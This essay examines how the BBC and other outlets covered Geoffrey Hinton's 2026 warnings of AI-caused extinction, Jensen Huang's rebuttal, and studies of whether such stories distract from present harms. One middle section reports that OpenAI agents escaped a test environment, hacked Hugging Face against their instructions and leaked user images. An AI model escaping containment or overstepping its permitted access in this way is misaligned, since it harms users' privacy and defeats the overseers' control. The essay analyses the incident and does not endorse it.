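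If nobody can estimate the risk, it is not obvious why 1% should be sillier than 10%. Hinton's best defence is probably that a very low figure implies near-certainty that things will go well, which needs evidence. That is a good reason to reject false confidence, but not a reason to choose 10% over 5% or 40%.

His timeline had changed more than his percentage. He told Newsnight that he had once expected the danger in 30 to 50 years, later in 10 to 20, and now perhaps in ten or less. A 10% risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year. Spread over ten years, it is about 1% a year, and at that rate the total after 30 years would be 27%, well above the range he gave on Today. If he accepted Hubinger's ten-year period along with the 10%, he had become considerably more worried since December 2024, even though the percentage was no higher. Hinton never said that the risk was the same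 every year, so the calculation only illustrates why a percentage is hard to interpret without a time period.

Asked how the worst might happen, Hinton mentioned dangers ranging from cyberattacks to a deadly virus developed by AI. On 16 September he briefed American senators. Later that month, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quoted him as saying that even without a bad actor, AI "may derive subgoals" that lead it to want to get rid of people. The BBC's written report in 2023 had tied that argument to a bad actor such as Putin.

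Hinton also sounded more hopeful about international rules than he had in 2023, when he told the BBC that an American halt would give China a lead. He argued on Newsnight that countries will eventually cooperate because they share an interest in preventing AI from replacing humanity, even though they disagree about much else. He was unsure whether they would do so in time. The two positions are compatible, since rivals can compete for an advantage and still fear the same accident. But a shared interest isn't enough for an agreement, because each country would be tempted to carry on in secret unless it knew that the others were complying.

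### Huang's attack on the predictions

The most prominent rebuttal came from Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. In mid-September he told the American broadcaster CBS that there was zero risk of AI ending the world by 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, pointed out that weeks earlier Huang had advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control.

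Huang criticised Hinton by name in an interview with the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein, released on 23 September. He called the warnings irresponsible and said that Hinton's predictions had all been wrong. NewsTomato reported his argument that a figure of 10% does not become science because a scientist said it. In *Enough predictions*, Scribner (2026) quoted him as saying that such forecasts "are hurtful".

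Huang's main example was radiology. In 凤凰网's *黄仁勋驳斥AI教父辛顿* (2026), he recalled that Hinton had once predicted AI would replace radiologists within five years and said medical schools should stop training them. Huang distinguished a job's tasks from its purpose. AI now reads scans better than people do, he said, but a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients. He said faster reading let hospitals treat more people, so they needed more doctors.

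This is a serious criticism of Hinton's reasoning. He was roughly right about what the technology would be able to do but wrong about its consequences. His argument about extinction also infers a system's effect on the world from its abilities, and he could be wrong there just as easily. He has not become more cautious about jobs. *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get even better* (Ma, 2025) reported his forecast that AI would gain the ability to "replace many other jobs" within a year.

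Huang's claim that every prediction failed goes too far. Hinton was right about neural networks when most researchers doubted them, and the biggest error about AI he has admitted was expecting it to advance more slowly than it did. Huang's estimate of zero has no more scientific basis than Hinton's estimate of ten percent, and Huang has a financial interest because his company sells AI chips. The two forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because Huang's ends in 2030 and Hinton's covers a decade or more.

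Hinton answered in a long Guardian interview in October, which Phoenix summarised. He said he was only conveying that something extremely serious might really happen, not predicting anything. He argued that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of rolling over, and that the number was meant to show that the risk was serious.

The comparison explains why the exact figure matters less than Huang supposed, since most people would refuse the car at 5% too. But it hides the fact that engineers can work out how often a car rolls over by testing it and counting accidents, while no such record exists for superintelligence. Hinton is also still partly open to the charge of predicting, because "10% to 20%" is worded as a forecast and audiences will treat it as one as long as he repeats it.

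### Hinton beyond the BBC

By the end of 2026, the BBC was one of several British outlets that had carried Hinton's warnings. He had told the radio station LBC that AI was an "alien technology" that could replace humans and had already developed consciousness, according to Heren, in *'Godfather of AI' warns 'alien superintelligence' could replace humans*. On 20 November, Channel 4 News published an interview with him, Kennedy's *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (2026). Hinton was pleased that Anthropic was warning about its own technology, and spoke of "alien beings" that could threaten mankind. The headline's reference to Chernobyl suggests a disaster that most people would survive rather than extinction.

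Hinton told the Guardian that Copernicus had shown humanity was not at the centre of the universe. Some people had still not adjusted to Darwin, he said, and people now had only a few years to get used to sharing the world with another intelligence. He was wary of discussing moral duties towards AI because he thought it would lose him his audience, and said he would rather be selfish and choose humans.

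The BBC still gave Hinton a large audience, and foreign outlets still repeated what he told it. But Phoenix relayed his Guardian interview too, as it had his Newsnight interview. Even in May 2023, the BBC was not the only outlet to interview him.

### Two claims from 2023, three years on

Hinton told the BBC in 2023 that GPT-4, the best model at the time, could do only simple reasoning. That description is now badly out of date. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Such an attack involves finding a weakness, working out how to exploit it and adapting when something fails. Even Huang, who thinks Hinton's fears are baseless, says that AI outperforms people at reading medical scans.

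The same incident is relevant to Narayanan's remark that AI was "nowhere near capable enough" for the risks in the extinction statement. OpenAI responded with more isolated test environments, restrictions on internet access and tighter control over its models' weights, according to Sky News' *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026). It also delayed parts of the development and release of its newest model, Astra, before concluding that the safeguards "sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm". A company would have little reason to delay a model that was nowhere near capable of severe harm. Narayanan may well have been right about the AI of 2023, but his remark no longer describes the systems of late 2026.

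Severe harm still falls far short of extinction. According to Fortune, the agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, which breached privacy but did not threaten human survival. Their escape proves that OpenAI's containment failed, not that they were seeking power. Hinton went further in the Guardian, saying that AI systems running out of control, communicating with one another and having emotional outbursts had moved from science fiction to fact. The reports support the first two claims better than the third, because a system trained on human writing can produce "my God" without feeling anything. Narayanan's other complaint, that talk of extinction distracts people from near-term harms, does not depend on how capable AI has become.

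## Criticism of the coverage and what research shows

The warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger in September 2026 set off a round of columns attacking how journalists report on AI and extinction. The science writer Philip Ball wrote one of the fullest in The New World, a British weekly. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, called the media "ill-equipped to handle such claims". For example, when the American channel CNN asked Coxon how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the escape of OpenAI's agents, and Ball thought CNN should then have asked whether that was all he had. Ball added that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his figure of 10%.

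### Criticism of the BBC by name

Critics have seldom singled out the BBC. Ball mentioned it once, because the American senator Bernie Sanders had told Newsnight that anyone who ignored the experts' fears would have to be a "moron". Ball objected to Sanders's reasoning but did not say what the presenter should have asked. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, a column for the British campaign Pull the Plug, complained that journalists "parrot the round numbers and seldom ask for evidence". He linked to two BBC reports, but only as sources for what Coxon and Hubinger had done. John Humphrys, a former presenter of Today, noted in *AI blessing or threat* that the BBC had led its news programmes on the extinction statement, and took this as a reason not to dismiss the story as scaremongering.

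Some people have complained to the BBC about its use of AI in marketing, rather than its coverage of AI. CultBox's *BBC abandons plans to use AI to promote Doctor Who after complaints* describes a small trial in which staff used AI to help draft promotional emails and phone notifications. The BBC's 2025 editorial guidelines also discuss AI, but the new passages described in Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* concern how programme-makers use the technology, not how reporters should cover its dangers.

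In May 2026 the BBC itself published the critics' case, in an article headlined "Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them". Emily Bender, who had been a guest on Inside Science in 2023, told the BBC that the warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Most of the criticism is about journalism in general, so how well it applies to the BBC depends on the BBC's own reports.

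### Extinction and present harms

The most common charge is that extinction stories take attention away from harm AI is already doing. Editors at the journal Nature made this charge in June 2023, when they told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) makes the same charge about data centres and AI weapons. Ball would rather talk about fraud, child abuse images, copyright and deepfakes. He cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who has argued that claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen for such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it.

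*Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, takes its title from the risk-management principle that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it needs to be before it deserves attention. That is a good reason to give extinction some coverage, but editors can't use it to decide how much of a bulletin the subject should take up.

Counts of published articles suggest that journalists give existential risk from AI fairly little coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles on the negative effects of AI, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Of these, 50.6% covered risks to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, 32.9% covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination, and only 7.24% covered existential risks. In Europe, the last figure was 9.0%.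 Right-leaning outlets covered existential risks more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

These figures are approximate because the researchers sorted the articles with a language model, whose categories often differed from those chosen by human readers. Counting articles also gives the same weight to a front-page story and a passing remark. Environmental harm appeared in only 1.86% of the articles, about a quarter as many as extinction, which supports Lennard's complaint about data centres. The researchers published their results by region and political leaning, so they give no figure for the BBC, even if its site was in the sample.

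*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared six countries and used a different list of risks. Of 2,114 British articles, 38.0% covered deliberate misuse, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and 36.8% covered social, economic and environmental harm. Another 18.9% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That category includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, so fewer than one in five articles can have been about an AI system that pursued its own goals. The Guardian, the Telegraph, the Independent and the Times supplied 1,515 of the British articles, and the study does not name the other 14 British sites. If the BBC was one of them, it supplied at most 191 articles, the number that came from the Times.

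Allaham and colleagues examined political leaning only in the United States, where right-leaning outlets tended to discuss AI safety in terms of extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote about chatbots with weak safeguards. They also cite an older British study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism. That study, *An industry-led debate* (2018), found that right-leaning British outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. This left-right comparison is of little use for assessing the BBC, which has a duty to be impartial.

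### More warnings and far more news

Journalists began to use more alarming language after ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles that 18 popular news sites, including the BBC, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch. A program labelled 49,120 sentences about AI with the situations their words describe, which linguists call semantic frames. For example, the verb "warn" evokes a warning, with someone who gives it and something it is about.

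The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and the share of labels that were warnings roughly tripled. But the total number of articles grew much faster, from 132 a month to 842. As a result, the number with a danger-related label rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. It would have reached almost 320 even if the tone had not changed, so most of the increase in frightening AI news that readers saw in 2023 came from the growth in AI coverage overall.

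Much of the danger described in the coverage was unrelated to extinction. Two people read 400 of the sentences with danger labels, half from before the launch and half from after. The share in which AI was the source of the danger rose from about a third to about two thirds, which Ryazanov and colleagues attribute largely to specific abuses such as exam cheating and email fraud. Vague or very broad threats roughly doubled, to about 30%. The study includes articles only up to 31 May 2023, the day after the extinction statement, so it covers Hinton's resignation but almost nothing after that. The researchers also did not report danger language for each site, so the BBC may have been calmer or more alarming than the rest.

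### The distraction experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how such stories affect readers, which article counts cannot show. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. Participants saw five headlines with their opening lines, either all about existential threats, all about immediate harms or all about benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much those outcomes would matter.

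The extinction headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. In the third, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

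One result points the other way. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers corrected for the many hypotheses they tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (an adjusted p-value of 0.051, against 0.05). The effect disappeared in the third experiment, so it may have been chance. But the third experiment recruited only Americans, and the second was the only one with British participants (1,500 of 3,000). The paper's title is therefore a little too confident. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

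The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline does not push other worries out of someone's mind, but they cannot show what happens when editors choose one subject over another. In the study, a story about extinction never took the place of one about biased software, and the control group read nothing. A ten-minute radio bulletin that spends four minutes on extinction, by contrast, has six left for everything else. The participants also read five items once and answered immediately, while a regular BBC listener has heard such warnings on and off for more than three years.

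They also cannot show what happens to governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Critics of the Bletchley summit had complained about this kind of distraction.

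Warnings about extinction may also be a poor way to raise public concern about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to learn what works. If they are right, extinction stories draw less public concern away from other AI risks than critics of those stories fear.

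Opinion polls are less useful than experiments for judging the media's influence. If a poll found more British people afraid of extinction from AI in June 2023 than in April, it would not show why. Humphrys recorded that between those months the Daily Mail, the Times and the Guardian all put the danger on their front pages, and the BBC led its programmes on it. Many people had also tried ChatGPT for themselves. A pollster could ask where people get their news, but those who already fear AI may follow the subject more closely. The Zurich study's 1,500 British participants are no substitute for a national poll, because the researchers recruited them through a paid survey site and balanced them only for gender and ideology.

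### Who gains from the warnings

A second criticism is that extinction stories advertise the companies they seem to criticise, because they make the companies' products sound very powerful. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories about rogue AI agents attract press coverage and impress investors. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, makes a similar argument about the industry's need for capital. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction a story that the industry has imposed, though in The New World he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said. These views are compatible, because a company can profit from its employees' fears even when those fears are sincere.

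*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) divides the argument into two claims, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and that this increase draws attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation for the link between extinction talk and investment, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the money then made people worry about how fast AI was advancing. This fits the events of 2022 and 2023 well, since news about AI had already multiplied before the extinction statement. It fits 2026 less well, because the warnings were then coming from inside a company that was about to sell shares. A company's profit from a warning is not evidence that the warning is false, and Hinton had left Google before he gave his.

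A better version of this criticism concerns how the coverage assigned blame. Many reports said that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" when it broke into Hugging Face. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI's engineers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have shut it down at any time if they had been watching. People who hear that a machine escaped will ask what it wanted, when it might be more useful to ask why nobody at OpenAI was watching it. But the model did find the route and use it against its instructions, so a good report should cover both what the engineers did and what the model did.

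Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of journalists' sentences about AI that describe it as thinking, knowing or speaking fell from 3.22% to 2.33% after ChatGPT's launch. But the articles they studied predate the agents of 2026, which act for hours on their own and are much easier to describe as characters.

### Godfathers and Nobel laureates

A third fault is citing a speaker's standing instead of the speaker's reasons, as Sanders did on Newsnight when he told viewers that Hinton had a Nobel prize for his work in the field. Ball replies that audiences do not hear about Hinton's claims on AI and consciousness, which dismay cognitive scientists. Calling Hinton a "godfather" has the same effect as citing the prize.

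Labels such as "godfather of AI" can help listeners decide whom to trust, since few can check an argument about neural networks themselves. Hinton's fifty years of building such networks are a good reason to trust him on what they can learn, but a weaker reason to trust him on the odds of extinction, which also depend on how companies, armies and governments behave. The BBC's May 2023 article used the nickname but also gave his argument about shared knowledge. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear is wrong, so the award is not enough to show who is right.

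Reporters also rely on a small group of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of 30 years of American and British news, in which the ten most cited AI scholars received 70% of the media attention. Women made up 6% of the experts, and journalists favoured experts from industry over those at universities. The reporters are a small group too. In another sample of 3,098 articles from four outlets over 11 years, Cade Metz alone had written more than 200.

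### Balance where experts disagree

The last criticism is false balance, which can be alleged from either side. Quoting a sceptic after every warning may suggest that half the field sees no danger, but if a report includes no reply, readers may think the whole field agrees with the warning.

The BBC has faced the problem of false balance before, in its coverage of climate change. Carbon Brief's *BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* includes comments from the climate scientist Ed Hawkins, who wanted the guidance to spell out what would count as false balance. Climate reporters can rely on decades of measurements and broad agreement among scientists, but there is no such agreement about AI. Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey of machine learning researchers in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%, if AI reached human-level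 intelligence. Nobody can check that estimate any better than Hinton's, but it shows that the typical respondent neither expected such an outcome nor ruled it out.

A debate between a believer and a doubter leaves out people who think extinction is unlikely but still worth a great deal of work to prevent. In September 2026 the American news site Zeteo published a pair of essays, one by the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks the threat is real and urgent, and the other by Marx, who thinks the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies. Neither represented that middle view. In WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, the New Yorker writer Joshua Rothman discusses a similar problem, which is that those who play up AI's power and those who play it down may both misunderstand it.

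The due impartiality rules do not require such pairings. Ofcom (2019) has a stricter rule for major political and industrial controversies and major matters of public policy. It asks for "an appropriately wide range of significant views", each given due weight, in one programme or in clearly linked ones. A dispute among computer scientists about whether machines would seek power might once have fallen outside this rule, but it became a matter of public policy when Sunak called a summit on the subject. The BBC's 2025 guidelines go further and cover "controversial issues" of any kind. According to Broadcast, the guidelines call for "good judgement" rather than a "mathematical formula" and leave room for "objective judgements".

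Under these rules Newsnight can interview Hinton alone, but the presenter then has to go beyond expressing surprise and put the strongest objections to him, ask where his 10% figure comes from and tell viewers how many of his colleagues share his view. The BBC also cannot assume that a sceptical item elsewhere balances a one-sided interview, because Ofcom counts programmes together only if they are on the same service, editorially linked and aimed at a similar audience. An Inside Science discussion on Radio 4 would not balance a Newsnight interview on television.

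Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, complains that coverage of the debate leaves the public without enough answers. Some of this is unavoidable because nobody has the answers, and an impartial report should make that clear. CJR, an American journalism review, argued in 2023 that the experts' disagreement was a reason to cover the question.

Ofcom also forbids broadcasters to misrepresent views, and this rule may matter more than the number of guests. The BBC's July 2023 report on the BCS letter gave sceptics plenty of space but made their claim sound stronger than it was, and adding another sceptic would not have corrected that mistake. Ofcom could not yet enforce the rule on the BBC's website.
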